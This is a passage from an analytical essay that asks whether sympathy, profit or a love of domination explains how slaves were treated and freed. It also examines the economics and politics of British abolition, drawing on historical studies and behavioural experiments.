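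Mittelbau-Dora, the camp whose prisoners assembled V-2 rockets in tunnels under the Harz mountains, is a closer comparison. Once production was under way in 1944, prisoners on the assembly lines generally had better conditions and a better chance of survival than those in the construction gangs outside. In 1943 the SS had also introduced bonus coupons, which prisoners who worked well could exchange for things such as cigarettes. The SS had little sympathy for the prisoners, yet treated them somewhat less badly in jobs where training and accuracy mattered, so sympathy is not needed to produce a gap between skilled and unskilled workers. Without sympathy, though, even the better treatment was atrocious. Guards hanged assembly workers whom they suspected of sabotage, and about a third of the camp's 60,000 prisoners died.

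### Who gained freedom, and at what price

Sympathy should be easiest to see in manumission, the freeing of a slave by the owner, because the owner gives up something he could sell. Rates varied greatly. Fenoaltea reports that American owners freed about 0.06 per cent of slaves a year in the 1850s. A tax on manumissions suggests about 16,000 a year in the late Roman Republic, or around 0.4 to 0.5 per cent of three or four million slaves. The historian P. A. Brunt dismissed such calculations as worthless, but other evidence also suggests that manumission was common in Rome. Cicero mentioned six years as a normal term of captivity. At Ostia, Rome's port, an inscription listing the town's slaves left a space after each slave's single name for the name they would take when freed.

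Greater kindness alone probably doesn't explain why Romans freed slaves so much more often than Virginians did. Southern law obstructed manumission, and more Roman slaves did work that owners preferred to reward. A Roman owner could also lose little by freeing a slave, since he often required the freed slave to keep working for him. Domestic slaves seldom had a chance to earn money, so their freedom was presumably a gift, but rewarding years of loyalty this way also encouraged other slaves to be loyal.

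Bodenhorn's *Manumission in Nineteenth Century Virginia* (2011) found that owners freed more productive slaves at younger ages. A simple profit calculation would suggest the opposite, because those slaves were worth more to keep. He argues that they could earn more outside slavery and so worked harder to buy their freedom. An owner moved mainly by pity would have had no obvious reason to free the most productive slaves first.

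Other patterns in the same records are harder to attribute to one explanation. Bodenhorn found that mixed-race slaves, and women who belonged to women, also gained freedom younger. Some mixed-race slaves were presumably their owners' children, but light-skinned slaves also sold for more, so their early freedom may partly reflect what they could earn. A mistress may have grown fond of a maid she saw every day, as Caplan would expect. Manumission became much less likely after Nat Turner's slave rebellion of 1831. Owners' feelings for their own cooks and nurses can hardly have changed so quickly, but freeing anyone now looked dangerous.

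Under Spanish rule, slaves in Louisiana could go to court to buy their freedom at the market price. They lost this right after the United States took over. *Capitalism and freedom* (2005), a study of the colony's slave records, concludes that such laws were quite important in determining the terms on which slaves bought their freedom. It also examines whether slaves paid more than the market price, as they might if an owner knew how badly they wanted to leave. A sympathetic owner should have charged less.

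John McDonogh, a rich New Orleans builder, let his slaves buy their freedom by instalments. He turned down 5,000 dollars for one man who could buy his own freedom for 600. McDonogh claimed that the scheme paid for twice as many slaves as it freed, and some economists took it as proof that selling slaves their freedom was good business. Fenoaltea thinks it looks more like philanthropy. Giving up the extra 4,400 dollars is strong evidence that McDonogh wanted something besides money, though his slaves were also excellent craftsmen, the kind whom owners had the most reason to reward.

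Family ties are the clearest sign of sympathy in the records, but they are hard to count. In Bahia, Brazil, the historian Stuart Schwartz found about two women for every man among slaves freed between 1684 and 1745, and nearly half of those freed had paid for their freedom. Some of the women were probably their owners' partners, and some of the children their owners' sons and daughters, but owners seldom admitted it in writing. Women also cost less to buy out. In New Orleans in the 1830s and 1840s, many of the people who freed slaves were themselves free black people, often releasing relatives they had bought for that purpose. Sympathy is enough to explain why a mother would spend years of wages to free her son, but we can infer little from this about how an owner would treat a stranger.

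## The wish to dominate, and cruelty to people seen as human

Mrs Hamilton, Douglass's neighbour in Baltimore, used to tell the two young women to move faster as she whipped them from her chair. She may have wanted the housework done sooner, or she may have enjoyed making them obey. A lack of sympathy would explain why their pain did not stop her, but not why she whipped them. A wish to dominate would explain the whipping and, unlike the other explanations, it predicts that some people will give up money to have others under their command.

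### Adam Smith on pride and profit

Adam Smith thought slave owners gave up profit in order to dominate others. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he argued that slaves cost more than free workers in the end, because a person who can own nothing has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible. Masters bought slaves anyway, he wrote, because "the pride of man makes him love to domineer", and nothing humiliates him more than having to persuade his inferiors. Smith concluded that men will generally prefer slaves to free workers wherever the law allows slavery and the work can bear the expense.

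Smith supported this with a comparison of crops. Sugar was the most profitable crop in the English colonies, followed by tobacco and then corn. Slaves did all the work on sugar plantations and much of it on tobacco plantations, but free people did most of the work in the corn colonies. On Smith's account, planters wanted to command others and bought as many slaves as their crop's profits allowed. But the same pattern would appear if pride played no part and working slaves in gangs raised output more in sugar than in corn.

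Later research on profits also weakens the argument. Smith used pride to explain why owners accepted a loss, but American slave owners earned about as much as other investors. If other investments yield 8 per cent, a buyer who wants only money will pay up to 500 for a slave who earns him 40 a year. If buyers also valued command over the slave at 10 a year, they would bid up to 625, and their return in money would fall to 6.4 per cent. The estimated returns show no such gap, though they are too rough to rule out a small one. Owners may still have enjoyed commanding people, even if they paid nothing extra for it.

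Smith gave his students a better example, the Scottish coal miners whom the law bound to their pits. He said these miners earned half a crown (30 pence) a day, while free miners at Newcastle earned no more than a shilling (12 pence), yet Scottish miners still ran away to Newcastle. Bondage kept wages high because it frightened off recruits. Weinstein explains that an employer could claim anyone who worked in a pit for a year and a day. Employers here do seem to have paid higher wages to keep their power. But a mine owner who freed his own men might have lost them to Newcastle before any recruits arrived, so owners may also have kept the system out of caution.

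Several scholars have read the love of domineering that Smith saw in masters as a kind of vanity, a wish for others to admire one's power. Santori (2025), in *Domination vs. Persuasion*, argues that Smith instead attributed it to pride, which Smith distinguished from vanity. Unlike a vain man, who doubts his own worth and needs admirers, a proud man is sure of his worth and cares much less what others think. In Smith's lectures, masters enjoy giving orders instead of having to bargain. If Santori is right, they would domineer just as much with nobody watching.

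But his reading brings the motive close to efficiency. A foreman who gives an order because explaining it would take an hour is saving time. He shows a love of domineering only if he still prefers to give orders when explaining would work better. Bernard Mandeville, whose *Fable of the Bees* Smith knew, described a pleasure that has nothing to do with convenience. He thought children enjoy dragging puppies and kittens around the house because they can do whatever they like with them.

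Smith's master dislikes having to persuade people he considers his inferiors. Hanson similarly suggests that people may want to dominate those they do not respect. If so, a loss of respect is more dangerous than a loss of sympathy. An owner who merely feels nothing for his workers will leave them alone once the work is done, but one who enjoys ruling people he looks down on has a reason to interfere in their free time too.

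### Rules with little connection to work

Many Southern owners interfered with their slaves' evenings. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* discusses *Advice Among Masters* (1980), the historian James Breeden's collection of what owners wrote about managing slaves, mostly in the mid-1800s. Hanson had thought Southern owners used pain mainly to get more work out of people doing simple jobs, but the book gave him a different impression. Slaves worked long hours, but so did poor Europeans, and owners tended to demand similar effort from all slaves of the same age, sex and health, even if some could have done more.

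Hanson concluded that slaves suffered more from their owners' many rules, most of which had little to do with shirking, theft or escape. Owners decided when slaves got up and went to bed, when they washed, what they wore, who could cook, who could marry whom and which church services they attended. Some owners enforced these rules with scoldings, fines or lost privileges, but beatings were the most common punishment. Rules varied widely between owners, who gave this as a reason to forbid visits to neighbouring plantations, where slaves might learn of more lenient rules.

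Hanson compared the plantations to small totalitarian governments. He suggested that people in charge of others have an unconscious habit of "dominance via paternalism", in which they justify their rules as helpful but use them mostly to display their power.

Owners may have had other reasons for such rules. A field hand who drank, slept badly or ate spoiled food could lose much of his value, so rules about diet and washing may have protected an investment. If so, we would expect owners to have been strictest where disease was common or slaves were expensive, and to have dropped rules that did not affect health. Many owners no doubt also believed they were improving their slaves, as parents do with children. We would expect an owner who sincerely believed this to have relaxed his rules for slaves who had shown they could manage without them.

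Fear of revolt explains the rules about travel and meetings better than the rules about clothes. After Nat Turner's rebellion, Virginia forbade black people, free or enslaved, to preach or hold religious meetings. If fear was the main reason for the rules, they should have tightened after every scare and wherever slaves outnumbered white people. Smith expected this pattern. *Gewgaws, Baubles, Frivolous Objects, and Trinkets* (Garrett, 2025) cites his remark that large numbers of slaves kept masters in continual dread and made them more severe. But fear and dominance are hard to separate, because an owner may think that a slave who obeys him about clothes is less likely to rebel.

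Overseers caused some of the suffering for reasons of their own. Few had a financial stake in the farm, and some owners gave them full discretion and refused to hear complaints. Hanson thought that even a small fraction of overseers could do great harm by using this freedom to beat and rape. If so, slaves would have suffered less where the owner approved every punishment. But Bennet Barrow, who did much of his own managing, still whipped often, so overseers cannot explain all of the suffering.

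It would be clear evidence of dominance if an owner kept a rule he knew was costing him money, for example by whipping his best picker at harvest for a disrespectful answer and losing several days of her work. Hanson's post gives no such case. Breeden's writers were describing ideal management to other planters, so their accounts are better evidence of what planters admired than of what they did. Barrow's many whippings over cotton picking also do not fit Hanson's impression well. Hanson may be right about the rules, but he was drawing on one book, and the owners in it had good reason to make their demands for work sound moderate.

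### Paying for power in experiments

An experiment can test whether people still want power when profit, fear and paternal duty are removed as motives. Pikulina and Tergiman (2017) did this with 288 students at Pennsylvania State University in *Preferences for Power*, a working paper that a journal published in 2020. In each round, a student could accept $12.30 for herself and $12.30 for an anonymous partner, or pay a fee, which varied up to $2, to set her partner's earnings at anything from nothing to $16.30.

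A student might pay for the power to decide out of generosity or spite, rather than because she liked having it. The researchers therefore later offered her the same result as a fixed option. A student who had paid $1 and given her partner $5, for example, now chose between $11.30 for herself with $5 for her partner, and $12.30 for each of them. If she had paid because she wanted her partner to end up with $5, she should have been willing to lose the dollar again, so if she took the equal split, she had apparently been paying for the power to decide.

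Of the 178 students who answered consistently enough to classify, 27.5 per cent would pay for the power to decide how much a partner received but not for the result itself, and another 4.5 per cent would pay something for both. Those who wanted only the power would pay up to $1.08 on average, about 9 per cent of what they could have earned. They gave their partners $9.91 on average, less than the $12.30 the partners would otherwise have received, but the amounts covered almost the whole range, so these students were not consistently cruel. Students who cared about the result nearly always gave the maximum.

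Almost none of the students paid for power alone when the recipient was a charity, or when paying meant a computer would set the partner's earnings at random. The students wanted to decide for themselves what happened to another person.

A newer experiment suggests that many people outside universities feel the same way. For *Who wants Power*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) recruited 1,800 people in six countries to divide money between two strangers. They looked for two divisions that a given participant liked equally, such as 2,000 points for each stranger, or 3,000 for one and 1,500 for the other. They then asked how much the participant would pay to choose between the two rather than let someone else choose. Someone who cares only about how the money is divided should pay nothing, because they like both divisions equally.

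Among the 1,514 people for whom the researchers could find such a pair, 41.4 per cent would pay to choose, and on average would give up 8.2 per cent of their money. Another 18.8 per cent would pay to avoid choosing. A participant who secretly preferred one division had an ordinary reason to pay for the choice, so the researchers repeated their analyses with only those whose earlier answers had been perfectly consistent.

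The participants who would pay more for power also put less weight on equality, were more favourable to authoritarian government, and scored higher on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of how far someone wants some groups to rank above others. This fits Hanson's suggestion loosely. But the participants knew nothing about the two strangers that would give them a reason to look down on them, so the wish for power does not seem to need disrespect. No one had an audience in either experiment, which counts against vanity as the whole explanation. There was also nobody to persuade, so what these people enjoyed was closer to what Mandeville's children felt than to the convenience Santori describes.

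Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, found instead that most participants valued the right to decide because they disliked interference from others, not because they enjoyed power. This may be compatible with Pikulina and Tergiman's results, since they also found little demand for power that affected others only by chance. But it suggests that a refusal to share control does not always come from a love of command. A planter who would not let his slaves choose their working hours, for example, may have feared depending on them.

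The experiments make it credible that a large minority of people value power for its own sake, but they can't show how much an owner would pay to keep it for life. Someone who gives up a dollar for a moment's power may not be willing to give up a tenth of a plantation's profit every year.

### What control does to effort

If control made people work harder, we would not need a love of command to explain why owners used it. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested whether control has this effect, using pairs of participants who acted as employer and worker. The worker had 120 points and could give any number of them to the employer, who received two points for each one given. Before the worker chose, the employer could set a minimum or leave the choice unrestricted.

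| Minimum the employer could impose | Average given under the minimum | Average given when left free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Workers gave about half as much when employers imposed the lowest minimum as when employers left them free, although a selfish worker would give nothing without a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. With the highest minimum, the extra points from selfish workers nearly made up for what employers lost in goodwill. Most employers chose not to impose a minimum, so they seem to have expected some loss from it.

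Later experiments found a smaller effect. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) ran four repetitions of the tests with the two lower minimums, with 476 participants. The results largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to undo its benefits. An earlier version of the paper, with three repetitions and 364 participants, had described its results as largely conflicting with the original. The safest conclusion is that control annoys many people enough to make them do less, but often remains profitable.

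These workers were free people who could reasonably expect some trust. A slave could expect very little, so one more rule may have done less damage to his goodwill. Goodwill also matters less where an owner can enforce a demanding minimum of work, as he could by weighing cotton every evening. Indulging a wish to dominate would then cost an owner fairly little money in the fields, but a lot in the skilled jobs where Hanson expects mild treatment.

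### Does seeing someone as human protect him?

One common explanation of great cruelty is that the perpetrators do not think of their victims as fully human. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith developed a version of this explanation in *Less Than Human* (2011). He argues that people can believe a creature looks human but is subhuman inside, and that this belief removes their normally strong inhibitions against hurting other humans. One of his examples comes from Morgan Godwyn, a clergyman who had served in Virginia and Barbados. In 1680 Godwyn reported, and condemned, the claim that Africans looked like men but were not really men.

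The philosopher Kate Manne disputes this kind of explanation in *Down Girl* (2017). She argues that recognising someone as human means recognising that he can be a friend or a colleague, but also a rival, a traitor or a usurper. The last three roles give people reasons for hostility that they could not have towards an animal. An owner can accuse a slave of insolence, but not a mule that kicks, because he thinks the slave understood what respect required and withheld it.

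The psychologist Paul Bloom made a similar argument in a 2017 *New Yorker* essay, *The Root of All Cruelty?* People humiliate their victims, which makes sense only if they think the victims can feel humiliation. In Vienna in 1938, crowds made Jews scrub the pavements on their knees while neighbours watched and laughed. The crowd's enjoyment depended on knowing that the people on the ground were doctors and shopkeepers who felt the disgrace.

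Slavery strongly supports Manne and Bloom. In an 1852 speech, Douglass said that Virginia had 72 crimes for which a black man could be put to death, but only two for which a white man could. He took this as an admission that the slave was a moral and responsible being. Breeden's planters demanded respectful speech and regular prayers, which nobody demands of livestock. Patterson's definition of slavery also includes the loss of honour, which only someone capable of having honour can suffer.

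Livingstone Smith accepted part of this objection. In *Making Monsters* (2021) he argues that people who dehumanise others see them as human and subhuman at the same time, and that this contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous. This explains why perpetrators humiliate their victims as well as why they call them vermin. It also makes the theory harder to test, because the theory now fits both torturers who treat their victims as people and torturers who treat them as animals.

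Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham distinguished two kinds of violence in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017). Instrumental violence is a means to something else, such as money, while people who commit moral violence think the victim deserves it. In their surveys, people who thought the victims had less capacity to think and feel were more likely to support sweatshop labour, experiments on animals and drone strikes that kill civilians, but no more likely to support the death penalty or drone strikes that kill terrorists.

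The researchers then described an imaginary stranger in humanising or dehumanising language. The dehumanising language made participants more willing to hurt him for money, but not more willing to hurt him for behaving immorally. When participants imagined punishing a stranger who had seemed less than human, they came to see him as more human. People who want revenge apparently want a victim who can understand why he is suffering.

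Participants in these five experiments only imagined violence, which is a poor substitute for studying real violence. The distinction still fits two uses of the whip on a plantation. An owner who whips a man to profit from his labour may find it easier if he thinks the man feels little. An owner who whips a man for insolence must already believe he has a mind, so persuading the owner of the man's humanity would not stop the whipping.

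Later work only partly supports the distinction. In 2022 Alexander Landry and colleagues counted words for mental states in Nazi propaganda. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists credited Jews less and less with human experience, as Livingstone Smith would expect. Once the mass killing had begun, they credited Jews with more planning and intention, which fits seeing them as enemies better than seeing them as animals. The change could also reflect what propagandists needed to justify at the time, and nobody can tell from such texts what the killers believed.

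Many studies of dehumanisation asked whether people deny human traits to members of other groups, but relied heavily on traits that people like. When Florence Enock and colleagues (2021) added unpleasant human traits, such as spitefulness, participants attributed more of them to groups they disliked. Some of what looked like dehumanisation may therefore have been dislike. Rai and his colleagues asked about the capacity to think and feel, so this criticism applies less directly to their results.

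Like some forms of cruelty, the wish to dominate probably needs a human victim. Mandeville's example of puppies shows that people can enjoy power over animals, but the master Smith describes enjoys not having to persuade, and only people can be persuaded. An owner with this taste may want workers with wills of their own so that he can overrule them.

### When owners can afford to dominate

If dominance costs money, competition should reduce it. The economist Gary Becker argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that an employer who refuses to hire good workers from a group he dislikes loses profit, so less prejudiced rivals can undersell him. Rivals can likewise undersell an owner who loses profit by whipping his best workers for talking back.

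Hanson drew a similar conclusion. He wrote that if close control of people's lives is efficient, a more competitive future will have more of it, and many people will in effect live as slaves. If rulers mostly make too many rules and punish too harshly, more competition will reduce that control. For that to happen, the people who give the orders must also face competition, and they often don't.

Suppose an estate yields 80 a year if its owner runs it for profit, but 60 if he domineers over his workers, and he values the enjoyment of domineering at 30 a year. If other investments yield 8 per cent, a buyer who wants only money will offer up to 1,000. The estate is worth 1,125 to the owner, who gets 60 in money plus 30 in enjoyment each year, so he will not sell. If he owes his lenders 70 a year, however, he has to change his methods or lose the estate. Falling crop prices could also force him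 to change. If they reduced the yield by 60 under either method, he would have nothing to live on unless he gave up domineering.

Competition is therefore hardest on owners with debts and thin margins, and affects owners much less if they are rich, own their land outright or face few rivals. Garrett says that sugar planters, protected by what amounted to a monopoly, earned enough to absorb the cost of slavery even if free labour would have been more efficient. They could also use their wealth to influence the law, so that others paid for some of their power. He does not think that owners in general would have sacrificed their interests to domineer. He reads Smith as saying that slavery lasted where it served both the owners' pride and their profits.

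People who manage someone else's money can indulge a wish to dominate even more freely, because they don't bear the losses. An overseer on a fixed wage lost nothing when a beating left someone unable to work for a week. Modern managers can be in a similar position, and *Adam Smith on Those Who Wish to Dominate Others* (Conversable Economist, 2025) observes that hierarchies in commercial firms leave some room for people who love to domineer. Owners may eventually dismiss such managers, but only if they can tell which losses the managers caused.

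Domineering can also lose its appeal, even if it costs no more than before, when people find other things to spend their money on. Smith thought this had happened to the great landowners of feudal Europe. They had used their surplus to feed crowds of dependants, who obeyed them in return. When trade offered the landowners luxuries, they sent the dependants away and gave their tenants long leases, exchanging their power for what Smith called "trinkets and baubles". Garrett asks why their love of domineering did not prevent this. Part of his answer is that the change was too gradual for them to resist, and that they earned far less than West Indian planters, who could afford both power and luxuries.

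## Why slavery and the enslavement of the defeated declined

The feudal landowners who sent away their dependants got luxuries in exchange. It is less clear what the British gained when Parliament banned their slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in the West Indies. The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky counted the campaign "among the three or four perfectly virtuous acts" in history, and according to The Victorian Web, the modern historian David Brion Davis thought Lecky was basically right. If so, abolition is Caplan's best evidence, because a whole country gave up money for strangers, but it doesn't support his case if slavery had simply stopped being profitable.

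### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that economic change led to the end of slavery in Britain's colonies. He thought that profits from the slave trade had helped to pay for Britain's early industry, which then outgrew the colonies. Colonial planters sold their sugar in a protected British market. As Brazil and French Saint-Domingue produced more sugar, this protection became a burden, and manufacturers who wanted wider markets turned against the planters. On this account, Parliament would have had reasons to abandon slavery even without sympathy for the enslaved.

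Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that slavery was still valuable to Britain, and that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interest. Figures in Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) support him. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. The decline that Williams described therefore came largely after abolition.

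A review in The New York Review of Books concluded, after a decade of debate, that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's argument. Other parts have more support. Recent research by Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth supports the claim that slave wealth helped early industry. Wright (2020) defends the claim that nineteenth-century industry no longer needed slavery. Free farmers could grow cotton efficiently on farms of any size, and the price of cotton returned to its prewar level after the American Civil War and Reconstruction. Wright's argument explains why many businessmen could afford to be abolitionists, but not why they became abolitionists, since being able to get cotton without slavery gives a mill owner no reason to pay for ending it.

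Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, looked for both motives. They collected about 12,000 petitions that towns sent to Parliament against the slave trade or slavery between 1788 and 1833. As industry grew, petitions increased about 19 per cent more in parishes with the most coal under them than in parishes with none. Manufacturers were the largest group of signatories to Manchester's 1806 petition, and they signed earlier than others.

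Manufacturers in Parliament had little to lose from abolition, since only one had links to slave ownership, compared with 30 per cent of members with merchant interests, 15 per cent of the gentry and 7 per cent of those with noble titles. Merchants were fairly neutral on abolition, while titled members leaned against it, though not by a statistically significant amount. If money alone had decided their votes, merchants should have opposed abolition more than titled members did. Manufacturers also spoke more about harm and fairness, even in debates unrelated to slavery. Word counts from speeches are a crude measure of values, and the study cannot cleanly separate the effect of manufacturers' weak interests in slavery from that of their hostility to it. It does suggest that people act on their sympathies more readily when they have little to lose.

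### What Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape tried to add up what the whole campaign cost Britain between 1808 and 1867.

| Source of loss | Average yearly cost, as % of national income |
|---|---|
| Business lost by slave traders and their suppliers | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to Britain's Caribbean colonies | 0.54 |
| Dearer sugar for households in Britain | 0.24 |
| Lost business in shipping sugar | 0.23 |
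| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, legal and diplomatic work | 0.05 |
| Total as they state it | 1.78 |

For a family living on £50 a year, 1.78 per cent is about 18 shillings. The items in the table add up to 1.95 per cent. The difference equals the entry for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may already have counted under the slave trade.

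The article calls Britain's campaign against the slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, but that depends heavily on how it counts lost trade. Patrols, diplomacy and compensation together cost 0.14 per cent of national income a year. By the article's own figures, rich countries later gave 0.23 per cent in development aid without commercial conditions. Most of the estimated cost is business that Britons gave up, but a shipowner who stops carrying sugar can carry timber instead, so he loses only the difference in profit. The article does not show how it calculated each entry, so it is hard to tell how far the estimate allows for this.

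Kaufmann and Pape also estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease. In *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, Sullivan puts the deaths at more than 1,500, but he counts only naval personnel. Kaufmann and Pape also include soldiers in West Africa, members of inland expeditions and officials.

The compensation was a single payment of £20 million, about 5 per cent of GDP at the time, and all of it went to the owners. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) notes that the government borrowed the money and made the last payments on the debt in 2015. Most abolitionists objected to the compensation, but Parliament consisted largely of rich men who did not want to set a precedent against property. The freed people got nothing and had to keep working for their old masters as "apprentices" until 1838. The sacrifice came mainly from taxpayers and consumers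 who had never owned a slave, so it is little evidence of whether owners would have given up their own profits.

The naval patrols are better evidence of a moral motive, because Britain gained nothing obvious from them. Marginal Revolution describes a study by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the patrols used over 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak, around 1850. When Parliament voted on whether to end them, ideology was the main explanation for support for keeping them. The patrols freed about 150,000 people, but an average of 525,000 slaves crossed the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850. The trade fell sharply only when Brazil began enforcing a ban in 1850, partly because British warships had entered Brazilian harbours in June and burned slave ships.

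### Religion and close elections

Kaufmann and Pape do not think general sympathy explains why Britain was willing to pay. By the mid-eighteenth century most Britons had long thought slavery immoral, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. The campaigners were mainly Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists who did not accept the authority of the Church of England. English law kept them out of the universities and many public offices. They saw the planters, the bishops and the aristocracy as parts of one corrupt system, and they grew more suspicious when planters harassed Dissenting missionaries in the West Indies.

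They were also afraid, because many believed that God punished nations for their sins and saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a warning. Conservative Anglicans shared this fear. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the cause of God's anger with England.

Someone who frees slaves to escape divine punishment acts partly out of prudence, but he must already believe that enslaving people wrongs them, or he would have no reason to expect punishment. Some petitioners gave a motive much closer to Caplan's. In a 1789 petition, 769 Sheffield cutlers wrote that they expected to lose exports to Africa but wanted the slave trade abolished anyway because it was inhumane. Kaufmann and Pape report this petition, though it fits poorly with their emphasis on religious fears.

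Dissenters were never close to a majority, so they needed help from politicians who cared less about slavery. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting deals "saintly logrolls". In an ordinary logroll, groups trade votes on each other's projects. The abolitionists had nothing to trade, because they would not compromise on slavery and disagreed about everything else. Politicians helped them anyway, at first to look responsive to the public and later to win elections. In 1807 the ruling class found it safer to give up the slave trade than to widen the vote. After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters, which was usually more than the gap between the main parties. When a Whig government proposed in 1841 to end the duties that kept out slave-grown sugar, 33 of its own members deserted it, and it fell.

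Five years later, in 1846, Parliament put cheap sugar first and voted to phase out the extra duty on slave-grown sugar. Protecting free-grown sugar had cost consumers at least £5 million a year. As British shoppers gained access to slave-grown sugar, demand for slaves rose in Brazil and Cuba. By the late 1840s ships were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, although the British navy was trying to stop them.

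### Markets, novels and distant strangers

These politics do not explain why so many people came to feel responsible for slaves they had never met. In *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility* (1985), the historian Thomas Haskell argued that people feel responsible for distant suffering only when they know of a fairly ordinary way to relieve it. Nobody in 1600 blamed a London shopkeeper for ignoring a famine in India, although he could in principle have sold his shop and sailed there with food. Markets then got people used to making contracts they had to keep months later and to thinking about the distant effects of their actions. Once a merchant could arrange a delivery in Jamaica, he could also imagine helping someone there, so doing nothing began to look like a choice.

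According to the Berkley Center's *Adam Rothman’s Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, Haskell denied that class interest could explain where abolitionism came from or why it became effective. He was arguing against Davis, who had linked abolitionism to the interests of a capitalist class that relied on free labour.

The boycott of slave-grown sugar fits Haskell's theory well. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) says the boycott united people across social and religious divides and gave every household something simple to do. Experiments offer some indirect support. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) ran money games in fifteen societies, many of them small, and found that people gave fairer shares to anonymous partners where households bought more of their food. But these partners came from the same communities, so the games do not show concern for distant foreigners.

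Merchants are the main difficulty for the claim that trade widens people's sense of responsibility. If it did, they should have led the abolition movement, but many of them had money in slavery, and Liverpool's had grown rich by shipping slaves. The Dutch had been a trading people for as long as the British, yet they produced no comparable mass movement and kept slavery in Suriname until 1863. Markets may have made it easier to act on sympathy for strangers, but they also made the slave trade profitable.

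Lynn Hunt gave novels a similar role in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007). In Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740), a servant describes in letters how her master tries to seduce her. Readers wept over Pamela, though they had perhaps never wondered what their own maids felt. Hunt argued that such books taught readers to see that people of another class or sex had inner lives like their own, and that this helped make human rights seem self-evident a few decades later.

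Abolitionists thought that sentimental literature worked, and *Humanity without Feathers* traces how they borrowed figures from it to make British readers feel for enslaved people far away. It is less clear whether this changed much. David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in 2013 that reading a short piece of literary fiction made people better at judging others' emotions, but later attempts to repeat the result failed. People who judge emotions well may also still be unwilling to pay more for sugar. Thomas Jefferson owned more than 600 people during his life, although he called Laurence Sterne's sentimental novels the best course in morality ever written.

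### Slaves who freed themselves

Slavery ended in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, through revolt and war, and the masters' sympathy had very little to do with it. In August 1791, slaves there rose and burned the plantations. Two years later, French officials, who were losing the colony to Spanish and British forces, tried to keep it by offering the slaves freedom. The government in Paris extended emancipation to its other colonies in 1794. When Napoleon sent an army to regain control, the former slaves defeated it and founded Haiti in 1804.

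Haitians still paid for their freedom. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs, largely to compensate the former owners. British taxpayers paid the owners in Jamaica, but Haitians had no sympathetic electorate in France to pay for them.

The revolt had mixed effects elsewhere. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, writes that the revolt and the panic over the French Revolution helped to halt reform in Britain for a time, and that William Wilberforce, the abolitionists' leader in Parliament, stopped pressing the cause. Once Britain was again at war with Napoleon, Haiti became in effect an ally. Planters in Cuba, meanwhile, bought more slaves to grow the sugar that Saint-Domingue no longer sold.

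A revolt makes slavery more expensive by raising the cost of guards and the risk of ruin, but owners may respond by tightening control, as they did in Virginia after Nat Turner's rebellion. Whether a revolt helps to end slavery depends largely on who has the power to abolish it. After slaves in Jamaica rebelled in 1831, the planters' militias killed hundreds of black people, burned chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries. This revenge disgusted British voters. Parliament could overrule the planters, who by 1833 could count on only 12 to 19 firm supporters in the House of Commons. Thomas Buxton, who had succeeded Wilberforce, warned in 1832 that the alternative to abolition was civil war in the colonies, which gave even members who felt nothing for the slaves a reason to vote with him.

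American slave owners had much more power over their own government. Kaufmann and Pape point out that abolition would have required a constitutional amendment ratified by three-quarters of the states, and conclude that only war could defeat the slave owners. Lincoln at first fought to preserve the Union. By 1863 he was freeing slaves in rebel territory, partly to weaken the Confederacy, and about 180,000 black men eventually served in his army. More than 600,000 soldiers died in the war. Northern sympathy for slaves mattered, because hostility to slavery helped elect Lincoln and alarmed the South into seceding, but sympathy would not have freed four million people without an army.

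### What victors did with the defeated

Caplan claimed on Econlib that without sympathy, abject defeat would lead to slavery. Ancient wars offer many examples. When the Athenians took the island of Melos in 416 BC, they killed the men and sold the women and children. Julius Caesar reported that he sold 53,000 people after taking one town in Gaul. But Athens and Rome left most of the people they conquered at home and collected tribute from them, which a conqueror can do without much sympathy.

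Suppose a king has captured a town and slave dealers will pay him 50 for each inhabitant. At 8 per cent interest, 50 now is worth the same as 4 a year for ever. A king who expects to collect more than 4 a year in tax from each person will do better to leave them where they are, but a raider who can't stay to collect tax will sell them. As rulers became better at holding and taxing territory, they had less reason to sell its people, whatever they felt about them.

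Captors could also ransom prisoners instead of enslaving them. After defeating the Romans at Cannae in 216 BC, Hannibal offered to sell his prisoners back, but the Senate refused, so he sold them into slavery abroad. The Roman historian Livy says that about twenty years later the Greeks bought the freedom of 1,200 of them as a gift to a Roman general. Ransom explains why nobody in medieval Europe enslaved a captured count, but not why, by the later Middle Ages, western Europeans seldom enslaved even an enemy archer whose family could pay almost nothing. His captors might kill him or let him go.

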